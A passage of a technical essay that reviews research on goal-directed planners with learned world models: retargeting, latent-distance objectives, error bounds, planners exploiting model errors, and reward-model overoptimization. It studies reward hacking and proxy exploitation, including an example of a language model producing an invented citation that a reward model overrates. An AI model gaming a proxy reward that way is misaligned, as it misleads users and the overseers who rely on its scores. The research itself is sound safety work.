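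The test of new goals used Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as pushing an object or picking it up. The physics stays the same across tasks, but the reward function changes. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded 97.6% of the time on those tasks but only 26.5% of the time on new ones. After training on 45 tasks, it succeeded 77.2% of the time on those and 17.7% on new ones. The model-free agent did worse on new tasks, succeeding 6.8% of the time after training on ten tasks and 10.8% after training on 45. The extra training to reconstruct images, which had helped on new levels, made almost no difference.

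Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons. MuZero collected its data while pursuing the old tasks, so its model may be poor elsewhere, and training on the old rewards may have made it represent mainly what those tasks required. The agent also had to discover the new reward, because nobody gave it a new reward function to plan with. This limits what we can learn about retargeting from the experiment. A developer who supplied the function would remove that obstacle but not the others. With another 10 million steps of training on the new tasks, MuZero's success rose to 94.1% and 76.7%.

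### Goals given as pictures

Some planners avoid these problems by having no reward function, value function or policy. Their developers train a world model on reward-free recordings of an agent moving around, then give the planner a picture of the outcome they want. An encoder turns the picture into a latent state, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted results come close to that state.

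Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model, or PLDM, is one such system. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, define its cost for a plan of H steps as

‖z_goal − ẑ₁‖ + ‖z_goal − ẑ₂‖ + … + ‖z_goal − ẑ_H‖

where z_goal is the latent state of the goal picture, ẑ₁ to ẑ_H are the predicted latent states, and each pair of bars stands for the distance between the two. Because every step counts, the planner prefers to arrive early. DINO-WM, a similar planner, counts only the distance at the end of the plan.

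PLDM's encoder learns together with its world model from the recordings, while DINO-WM uses a fixed encoder that had already learned general visual features from images. V-JEPA 2-AC, Meta's model for controlling robot arms, also keeps a pretrained encoder fixed. In all three, developers can change the goal by supplying another picture, and nothing from the old goal remains to interfere with the new one. Everitt and colleagues described the risk that a fixed objective will evaluate the agent's beliefs incorrectly after retraining. Using pictures as goals reduces this risk because the same encoder processes the goal and the current view, so if the encoder changes, developers can encode the picture again.

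Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with five model-free methods on 23 sets of recordings from two simple navigation worlds. Four of the methods train goal-conditioned policies, which take the destination as an input. The fifth, HILP, learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, and trains a policy to move in any direction through it. HILP is a *zero-shot* method, meaning that it can attempt a task specified after training without learning anything further. The comparison covered six abilities:

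| Ability | PLDM | Model-free methods |
|---|---|---|
| Using plentiful, good recordings | 79.6% success | 86.0% to 100% |
| Learning from few recordings | Nearly 50% with a few thousand recorded steps | Less successful |
| Combining partial routes, with no recorded trip through a door | 34.4% | HILP 100%, the others 8.4% to 26.3% |
| Learning from random movements | Fairly robust | HILP fairly robust, the others poor |
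| Avoiding a pursuer, a new kind of task | Better than HILP | The goal-conditioned policies cannot attempt it |
| Finding the way through new mazes | Succeeded after training on as few as five layouts | Failed as the layouts became less familiar |

The pursuer test comes closest to retargeting. PLDM received the pursuer's position as if it were the goal, but with the sign of the cost reversed, so the planner maximised its distance from the pursuer instead of minimising it. This required no retraining. A goal-conditioned policy can accept a new destination, but it has no setting for avoiding one.

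Despite this flexibility, PLDM was the least successful method when recordings were good and plentiful, and testing it took about 100 times as long because it planned at every step. The agent was only a point moving around a flat map, and Sobal and colleagues don't know whether the results would carry over to physical robots.

### Does latent distance measure what people want?

In a goal-image planner, developers know exactly where the objective is, since it is a short formula for distance. But the formula measures distance between lists of numbers that a learned encoder produces. Someone who shows the robot a picture of a parcel on a shelf probably wants the parcel on the shelf and doesn't care which way the robot is facing. The formula doesn't include that preference, so how much each difference counts depends on how strongly the encoder represents it.

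Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, measured how closely latent distance follows the physical differences that matter for a task, such as differences in an object's position and angle. They compared the two across many pairs of images for DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, a newer planner whose encoder and world model are trained together. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the pairs in the same order, and 0 that they had no consistent relationship. The table also shows how often each planner reached the goal, averaged over several amounts of search.

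| Task | LeWorldModel: correlation | LeWorldModel: success | DINO-WM: correlation | DINO-WM: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into place) | 0.13 | 63.9% | 0.70 | 51.7% |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 0.18 | 78.8% | 0.46 | 73.3% |
| Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | 0.00 | 64.3% | 0.46 | 62.5% |
| Two-Room (navigation) | 0.41 | 82.5% | 0.85 | 98.2% |
| PointMaze (navigation) | 0.52 | 80.9% | 0.50 | 90.4% |

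Despite the low correlations, LeWorldModel's latent states contained information about the block and the arm. Hu and colleagues could train a simple network to predict most of the physical quantities accurately from those states. But this information had little effect on the distance between states.

A planner that minimizes distance in latent space can misplace the parcel even when the latent state records its position exactly. For example, a latent state might contain two numbers, the direction the robot faces and the parcel's position multiplied by 0.1. Multiplying the second number by 10 recovers the exact position. Plan A puts the parcel in the right place but leaves the robot's direction off by 1 unit, so its squared latent distance from the goal is 1. Plan B matches the direction but leaves the parcel 3 units away, so its squared latent distance is 0.3² = 0.09, and the planner chooses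 it. If direction and parcel position are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the correlation between squared latent distance and squared parcel distance is only 0.01.

A developer who checked this planner by reading the parcel's position from its latent states would find nothing wrong. To check the objective, they would have to test which differences change the cost and by how much.

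The figure of 0.13 for Push-T may make LeWorldModel's objective look worse than it is. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the figure but traced it mostly to a ceiling on latent distance. This distance grows quickly when the block first moves. By 32 pixels, it is already 88% of the distance between unrelated scenes, so it can grow little after that. Among the closest 5% of pairs, the correlation was 0.41. The planner therefore gets a reasonable signal near the goal and a weak one far from it. The paper also found that changes to the goal picture too small for people to see could make the planner pursue a different outcome, cutting its success on Push-T from 87% to 32%.

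A better match between latent distance and physical difference doesn't guarantee better planning either. DINO-WM had a much higher correlation than LeWorldModel on Push-T but succeeded less often. The likely problem was its prediction error, which was about eight times LeWorldModel's relative to the typical distance between each model's own latent states. Hu and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best one the planner considered. One part of the limit depends on how well latent distance tracks physical difference and the other on prediction error, so the limit is zero only if both the tracking and the predictions are perfect.

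Their remedy, SCALE, adds a term to LeWorldModel's training that rewards a high correlation between latent distances and physical differences. It raised average success on all five tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points. For comparison, they trained another version to make the physical quantities easy to read without requiring them to affect distance. That version did slightly better than SCALE on Push-T but worse on the other four tasks, and on PointMaze it did worse than the original LeWorldModel.

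SCALE needs a list of the physical quantities that matter. Hu and colleagues chose theirs by judgement, leaving out velocities and quantities that largely repeated others. *SWIM* (2026) points out that the method depends on this list and weights every item equally, so a redundant or irrelevant item can distort the distances even when training succeeds. If the list for a parcel robot includes the parcel's position and the robot's direction, SCALE will train the encoder to treat both as important, regardless of what the person supplying the goal picture cares about. Developers can quickly replace the picture, but they would have to retrain the encoder to change those priorities.

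## Does more planning exploit errors in the world model?

Even with the right objective, a planner can choose badly if its world model is wrong. Prediction errors have more steps to build up when the planner looks further ahead, and a planner that compares more plans has more chances to find one whose predicted value is too high. But more planning can also find better plans, so whether it helps depends on how large the model's errors are and where they occur.

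### How errors grow with the horizon

In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the *simulation lemma*, which limits how far a world model can misjudge the value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the model's largest error in predicting the reward at any state. Let ε_T be its largest error in predicting the next state, adding up the errors in the probabilities of all possible next states. A policy's value in the model then differs from its real value by at most

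ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count. It is 10 when the discount rate γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The limit on the effect of reward errors grows in proportion to the horizon. The limit on the effect of errors in predicting the next state grows with roughly the square of the horizon, because one wrong prediction can put the model in the wrong state for every later step.

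The robot that guards the office earns 1 for each step it spends there. Its world model predicts that it can stay forever. In reality, there is a 1% chance after every step that someone will wheel it out and lock the door permanently, so ε_T is 0.02.

| Discount rate | Predicted value | Real value | Overestimate | Limit from the original lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
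| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 77 | 256 | 1,108 |

With a discount rate of 0.997, no policy can be worth more than 333, so a limit of 1,108 rules nothing out. Lobel and Parr trace the problem to the original proof, which lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step until it has misplaced more than 100%. In fact, at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ of the probability is still in the right place after t steps. Their corrected limit is

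1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The guard robot's overestimates equal this limit exactly, so nobody can tighten it without further assumptions.

The lemma limits the gap between one policy's value in the model and its value in reality, but an agent uses the model to choose between policies. The model's estimate might be too low for the best policy by the full limit and too high for another by the same amount. So the policy that looks best in the model can be worse in reality than the best policy by up to twice the limit. With a 1% error and a discount rate of 0.9, the shortfall can reach 1.7 out of a possible 10.

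*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses planners that, like DINO-WM, score only the final state of a plan, in worlds where each action has only one possible result. Its upper bound on the loss grows in proportion to the number of planned steps, not the square of that number, because a score for the final state includes the accumulated error only once, whereas a sum of rewards includes it at every step.

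### When the model reverses a preference

A wrong value does no harm if the agent would have made the same choice anyway. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation by the order in which a model ranks policies. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

real value of A > real value of B, but predicted value of B > predicted value of A

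Suppose the delivery robot can reach the storeroom through the sticking kitchen door, which opens 70% of the time, or by another route that works 80% of the time. If its world model overestimates the door's chance of opening as 75%, the planner still chooses the other route, but an estimate of 90% makes it choose the door.

Ranking every policy correctly is harder for a world model than ranking two correctly. A policy can choose each action with any probability, so there are infinitely many policies that differ only slightly. The paper proves that reversals are nearly unavoidable among such policies. On any set that contains a policy and all slight variations of it, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks them all in the order of their real values, or they all have the same value in the model or in reality.

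A small example shows why. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, and raising either one by a tiny amount adds 1 unit of true value. The model correctly predicts 1 for the first but predicts only 0.9 for the second. Lowering the first by 0.95 of that tiny amount and raising the second by the full amount changes the true value by 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, but the model predicts a change of 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05, so it ranks the old policy higher. A trade like this exists unless the model gets the relative importance of every adjustment right. Ruling out bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the set of nearly optimal policies, as well as the set of nearly deterministic ones.

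*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a closely related result for rewards. It calls a stated reward *hackable* if it ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A stated reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's preferences, but one that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

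That robot has only eight policies, since it either cleans each room or doesn't. If its policies could vary continuously, an imperfect reward would be as hard to keep safe as an imperfect model. Skalse and colleagues prove that the stated reward would then be hackable unless it ranked all policies as the true reward does or gave them all the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives both theorems from a single argument. It also shows that every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking, where the model is right but a wrong reward reverses the same preference. The converse is false, because when reward depends only on which action the agent takes and the agent takes the same action everywhere, a wrong reward can reverse a preference but a wrong world model cannot.

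The parallel also fails for short lists of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a finite list there is always a stated reward that differs from the true one in its ranking but never reverses a preference, apart from a special case that the later paper rules out. There is no such guarantee for world models. The later paper's counterexample has two rooms and three policies. One policy earns the reward at every step in both rooms, another never earns it, and the third earns it in only one room. Every possible world model ranks these policies in the same order, so no exploitation occurs, but there is also no safe model with a different ranking. Nobody has found the exact conditions under which such a model exists for finite lists in general. A developer who limits a planner to a short list of plans therefore can't assume that a simplified world model will be safe for that list, although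 it may be.

### A safe horizon

A reversal may be too small to matter. The paper therefore defines a weaker kind of safety that tolerates reversals up to a size ε. A model fails this test only if reality prefers one policy by more than ε while the model prefers the other by more than ε. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any event at the next step, across all states and actions. Using Lobel and Parr's limit, the paper proves that the model passes if the effective horizon is no longer than

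H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

If ε equals the most an agent can earn in one step, which is 1, and δ is 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires cutting δ to 0.01%. A simpler, slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ). MuZero used a discount rate of 0.997 for Atari games, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, δ would then have to be about 1 in 110,000.

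Since δ is the largest error anywhere, a single bad prediction can greatly shorten the guaranteed horizon. If a model assigns probability 1 to a locked storeroom door opening, δ is 1. The guaranteed horizon then falls to 1 + ε, or two steps when ε is 1, even if every other prediction is perfect.

The formula describes the worst case, and actual reversals can be much smaller. The paper gives two examples of exploitable models with a discount rate of 0.9. The formula allows reversals of up to 8.8 in the first and 8.5 in the second, but the largest actual reversals are 0.66 and 4.35.

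The theorems don't show whether an agent would ever encounter the two policies that its model ranks wrongly, or whether choosing the worse one would hurt anybody. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorems apply equally to planners and to policies trained inside a world model, such as Dreamer's. Only an agent that learns entirely from the real environment has no separate world model to exploit.

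### Accurate models that plan badly

The guarantees depend on a model's worst error, which developers usually can't measure. They can measure average error on recorded data, but this may be a poor predictor of how well a planner will do.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately altered a world model to make its planner perform worse. The planner used the cross-entropy method to balance a pole on a cart and originally earned a reward of 176. The researchers then searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its weights, that would lower the reward without making the model's predictions of recorded data worse. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on the recorded data slightly improved. Ordinary training doesn't search for such changes, so the experiment shows only that the usual accuracy test would miss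 them.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) found a similar mismatch without sabotage. It compared three versions of LeWorldModel on the TwoRoom navigation task. Their errors in predicting the next step were 83%, 41% and 12% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. When the goal was far away, the least accurate version reached it 80% of the time, while the other two reached it 14% and 26% of the time, both worse than random actions. The paper suggests that an accurate model sharpens the differences between plans, which may lead the search to choose near-maximal actions that overshoot. When the goal was close, the more accurate models planned better.

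### Exploiting the model during training

The best-known case of model exploitation involves an agent that doesn't search when it acts. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a world model on 10,000 recordings of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs, and the agent scores a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. The researchers then trained a policy entirely inside the world model and tested it in the real game.

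In early experiments, the policy learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing. When a fireball did start to form, certain movements made it disappear. These tricks didn't work in the real game. The policy could find them easily because it received the model's internal memory as an input, which gave it more information about the simulation than a player has about the game.

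Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust the randomness of the model's predictions with a setting called *temperature*. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and averaged its scores over 100 attempts in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

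A policy that acts at random scores 210 in the real game, so the two policies with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful for it. At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters never fired. Raising the temperature made the model more random and the tricks less reliable, and the policy trained at 1.15 scored well above 750, the threshold for solving the task. At 1.30, the simulated game was so hard that the policy learned less.

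The finished policy was a single layer with 1,088 weights that turned the model's current state directly into an action. The search took place during training, when an evolutionary algorithm tried many sets of weights in the world model and favoured those with high scores. Choosing a policy over a planner therefore doesn't prevent model exploitation if the policy trains inside a model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a policy can keep the biases it learned from imagined experience even if it never uses the model again.

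But developers have a better chance of noticing the problem in a trained policy than in a planner. Ha and Schmidhuber could run their finished policy in the real game and see it score 193. Skalse and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for learned rewards, which is to train a policy on them in a controlled setting and test it before deployment. A planner runs a new search at every decision, so testing covers only the plans it finds during the test, and a later search may find an exploit that never came up.

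### Plans that get worse as the search continues

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often a planner's search ends in an exploit. They compare such a plan to an adversarial example, an image altered until a classifier confidently mislabels it. They used world models released by other researchers and carried out the planner's current plan in the simulator after every round of search.

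In a task called Wall, an agent must pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. DINO-WM planned the route with the cross-entropy method, trying 300 action sequences per round. After 11 rounds, 56% of its plans reached the goal, but this fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking, but the actual distance shrank until about the 11th round and then grew.

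Tian and colleagues repeated the test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, which averages sampled plans, giving more weight to those with better predicted outcomes. The table shows how often the final plan failed on problems that were solved in at least one round.

| Task and world model | Lost with the cross-entropy method | Lost with MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 52% | 68% |
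| Wall, JEPA-WM | 14% | 32% |
| Reacher, LeWorldModel | 47% | not tested |
| Cube, LeWorldModel | 16% | 17% |
| TwoRoom, LeWorldModel | 7% | 7% |
| Push-T, LeWorldModel | 8% | not tested |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 6% | not tested |
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 0% | not tested |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 0% | not tested |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 8% or less. These figures can exaggerate the harm from extra search, because they count a problem as solved if any plan along the way happened to work. On Cube, the planner lost 16% of its solved problems by this measure, but its success rate fell only from 68% in the best round to 64% at the end.

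The results for DINO-WM on Wall also stem from an unusual fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving only one. The model learned both movements, and the search exploited the contradiction by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 82%, and the share of solved problems that were later lost fell from 52% to 5%. The model's error on held-out data looked normal before the correction, so the usual check would not have revealed the fault.

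Keeping actions within the range of the training data prevented some failures on Wall but reduced the share lost only to 37%. On Cube it did not change the share lost, because the bad plans mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

### Why the model cannot spot its own bad plans

One remedy might be to have the world model flag suspicious plans. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores on problems the planner had already solved, where a later plan might no longer work. They measured how often each score ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one. A perfect score would do this every time, and random guessing would do it half the time.

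The model's predicted distance from the goal was right 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube. This is expected, since the search had already lowered that distance for every plan. Checking whether the predicted final state looked unlike anything in the training data did no better, at 47% and 46%. When a plan exploits the model's errors, the model predicts that it will end in an ordinary state near the goal. Scores based on the planned actions did slightly better on Wall, at 63%, because many bad plans there used unusually large actions.

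Tian and colleagues found more useful evidence in the relation between a plan's actions and its predicted states. Their *round-trip check* uses a small extra network that looks at two consecutive states and estimates how much action it would take to get from one to the other. It learns this from the recordings that trained the world model. During planning, it does the following for each candidate plan:

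1. Take the states that the world model predicts for the plan.
2. Estimate the action needed to get from each predicted state to the next.
3. Compare these estimates with the actions in the plan.
4. Add a penalty to the plan's cost for any mismatch.

Suppose a plan calls for 10 units of movement between two predicted states that 5 units of movement would normally connect. The plan gets a penalty for the difference, even if its predicted end is exactly at the goal. If ĉ is the predicted cost and r is the average squared mismatch, the planner now minimises

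ĉ + β × (σ_c / σ_r) × r

where σ_c and σ_r measure how much ĉ and r vary among the plans in the current round. Dividing one by the other puts the penalty on the same scale as the cost, and β sets its weight.

These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five actions lead to the same state. The check therefore compares only the total of each group of five. On TwoRoom, the small network estimated the total almost perfectly but couldn't recover the individual actions at all.

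The check raised success from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, and added at most 3.1% to planning time. With JEPA-WM and MPPI on Wall, success rose from 56% to 94%. The check didn't significantly improve any of the six combinations that had lost few problems. In one of them, JEPA-WM on Push-T, success fell from 67% to 52%. Developers would therefore need to test a planner before deciding whether to add the check.

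The penalty is part of what the planner optimises, so the search can exploit errors in it too. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search on Wall to 60 rounds, success with the penalty fell from 76% to 65%, still far above the 28% without it.

Replanning can also reduce the damage. On Wall, the planner reached the goal by its second plan 88% of the time, but in that test it stopped each search after 10 rounds, before the plans started to get worse. The check made almost no difference there. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

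### Choosing among plans and improving them

A long search can also stop improving plans without making them much worse. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with H-JEPA, a world model that plans at three levels, by having it steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. H-JEPA's planner uses a gradient-based method to make up to 90 small changes to a plan.

The actual error at the end of the plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 changes. It was 22.8 after 30 changes and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error fell throughout, so the gap between the predicted and actual error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

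Liu and colleagues then tested whether the same world model could still distinguish good plans from bad ones. They saved 300 moments from the maze task and, at each one, had the model rank eight plans from each of three sources, then carried out every plan from the same starting position. Choosing at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the plans | Correlation with actual results | How often the model chose the best plan | Actual error of the chosen plan |
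|---|---|---|---|
| Long search with the model | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar positions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 |
| Proposals from a separate learned network | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 |

The model ranked recorded actions and learned proposals usefully, but it ranked plans from its own long search no better than chance. This is because errors affect the ranking only when they differ between plans. If the model underestimates the cost of every plan by 5, the best plan still comes first. But a search that keeps changing a plan can lower its predicted cost either by improving the plan or by increasing the model's underestimate. The longer the search continues, the more of the reduction may come from the underestimate.

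The chosen plan had a smaller actual error than the best-ranked recorded actions, even though the correlation for the searched plans was near zero. All eight plans had a low predicted cost after the search, which left little to rank them by. The recorded actions were easy to rank but often led somewhere other than the goal.

Liu and colleagues built CriticJEPA to use the world model mainly to rank plans, which a learned network proposes for the current state and goal. This raised success in the maze from 67.6% to 78.7% with about 1% of the computation. Making five small gradient-based changes to each proposed plan, with a penalty for straying far from the original, raised success to 89.1%. On one version of the model, success was 84.0% with no changes, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with 20.

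Developers can still retarget CriticJEPA by supplying a different goal picture, and it succeeded on 92% of attempts at new combinations of start and goal. But its proposals come from a network that learned by treating the result of each recorded action sequence as its goal, so CriticJEPA is likely to work best on goals that the recordings show how to reach. As with MuZero's policy prior, keeping the search close to familiar behaviour makes the world model more reliable but unfamiliar goals harder to reach.

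### When more search helps

Some planners fail because they search too little. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from model exploitation by taking problems that a planner failed and having its world model score a plan known to work. The paper calls the failure a *search failure* if the working plan scores higher than everything the planner tried, and a *scoring failure* if one of the planner's own attempts scores higher.

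On Push-T, search failures made up 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28. On Wall, they made up 19 of 25. On Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, the model never scored the working plan as better. The objective was sound there. When Jia and colleagues applied it to the real outcomes of plans, it ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time, compared with only 54% when they applied it to predicted outcomes.

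A search four times larger brought the planner closer to the goal only on the tasks where search failures were common. In Meta-World, the planner did better without its model. Averaging 30 action sequences from demonstrations of similar movements solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while using the model to choose among such sequences solved at most 87.

These findings about Wall are compatible with those of Tian and colleagues, who saw plans there get worse as the search continued. A search may replace a working plan with one that the model overrates, and still miss another working plan that the model would have rated higher than either. A search failure in Jia and colleagues' sense therefore doesn't rule out exploitation.

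Their theory also suggests that the size of the model's errors matters more than the number of plans. If N plans are about equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chosen plan looks better than it is by about

σ√(2 ln N)

For 9,000 plans, that is 4.3σ. Quadrupling the number of plans to 36,000 raises it only to 4.6σ, whereas doubling the size of the errors doubles it. This is a mild form of the optimizer's curse. The cross-entropy method can do worse because it doesn't choose from a fixed list of plans. Jia and colleagues also found that the type of failure changes with the model and the goal. When they stored the Push-T models' weights less precisely, most failures became scoring failures. Doubling the distance to the goal turned half of DINO-WM's failures into scoring failures.

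Other experiments confirm that extra search can help. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned model with the environment's true dynamics and found that a planner with a limited search budget could still fail. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), both searching more widely and replanning more often raised success rates. With a small search budget, replanning raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.1% on Push-T and from 61.8% to 89.6% on PointMaze. For the same total amount of search on Push-T, one large search solved 70 of 144 problems, compared with 52 for several small ones.

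Developers also can't avoid errors simply by shortening how far ahead a planner looks. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that models predicting five steps ahead could guide a robot reliably only towards targets five to ten steps away, while the full tasks took 16 to 53. Even when a real simulator replaced the model, with the same five-step lookahead, success fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty. A short horizon limits how far errors can build up, but the planner may not be able to tell which actions lead towards a distant goal.

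LeCun proposed planning at several levels for such tasks, so that the upper levels can set nearer targets for the lower ones. But the upper levels choose those targets by searching over predictions, so they can exploit errors too. Liu and colleagues translated H-JEPA's highest-level targets into positions in the maze. In failed attempts, 14.3% of the targets were close to a wall and 2.3% were inside one, compared with 7.1% and 0.9% in successful attempts. The planner had therefore set itself some targets it could not reach, even though the developers had given it a reachable goal picture.

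## Does search exploit a learned reward more than training does?

A planner with a perfect world model can still choose badly if its reward model is wrong. A policy trained on the same reward model can learn the same mistakes, because reinforcement learning also favours whatever the reward model scores highly. Critics of planners expect search to exploit these errors more than training does, but researchers have compared search and training mainly in language models, with mixed results.

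### Searching when acting or training beforehand

The simplest way to search against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) likens this kind of selection to planning in Go. Best-of-n sampling requires no world model, because the reward model scores finished answers. In training, developers instead adjust the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable, and the user sees the first answer it writes.

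Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, such as an impressive but invented citation, that the reward model scores far above any honest answer. Best-of-n sampling returns the trick whenever it appears among the n answers. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1.6% when n is 16 and 63% when n is 1,000. If a developer raises n from 16 to 1,000, the higher probability applies from the next prompt, without any training.

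Training changes how often the model writes the trick in the first place. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If β is 1 and the trick scores 10 while honest answers score 0, the multiplier for the trick is about 22,000, which raises its share of answers from 0.1% to 96%. Real training only approximates this solution, but what it learns stays in the weights, so the model will keep using the trick until someone retrains it or restores an older version. The developer can undo the effect of search by lowering n or replacing the reward model.

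*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar distinction for prompts. A misleading explanation that a model produces while refining one answer may affect only that answer, but a misleading instruction saved in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. Developers can at least read a saved prompt and restore an earlier version.

Search and training also depend on different scores. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) explains that ordinary training improves the average score, while best-of-n sampling depends on the highest scores. In the example, the trick adds only 0.01 to the original model's average score, but best-of-n sampling selects an answer that uses it whenever one is among the samples.

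Training can still find serious exploits. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying ability in four environments with flawed rewards. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold, so tests of weaker agents would have given little warning.

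*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that the ranking reversals that make a reward hackable, in Skalse and colleagues' sense, can be harmless or even helpful when a policy learns by policy gradient, the usual method of adjusting its weights towards higher reward. Errors that leave the ranking intact can still slow learning.

### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested search and training with the same reward models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human preferences and treated its scores, the *gold* reward, as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers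 against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling, a simple form of search, or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

They measured how far each method had moved from the original model by *KL divergence*. This takes the answers that the new method produces and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. For best-of-n sampling, it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. To see why, rank all possible answers by proxy score from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. The original model draws every rank equally often, while best-of-n sampling draws rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n among the chosen answers.

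When n is 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84. When n is 1,000, it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91. Taking about 60 times as many samples therefore only triples the divergence. Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, as their measure of distance, which gives 1.35 and 2.43. The gain in gold reward closely followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

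If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve gives these results:

| Samples (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning had to move much further from the original model than best-of-n sampling did to achieve the same gain, and also to do the same damage. Best-of-n sampling chooses among answers the original model wrote, so it stays close to that model. Each step of training starts from the policy the last step produced, so the distance keeps growing. At a given distance, then, search seems to exploit the proxy more. But Gao and colleagues warn against using distance to compare the methods, because a policy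 can change in many ways unrelated to reward.

At equal proxy scores, the methods' results were much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak in gold reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that search is generally worse. It covered one kind of task and used mostly default training settings.

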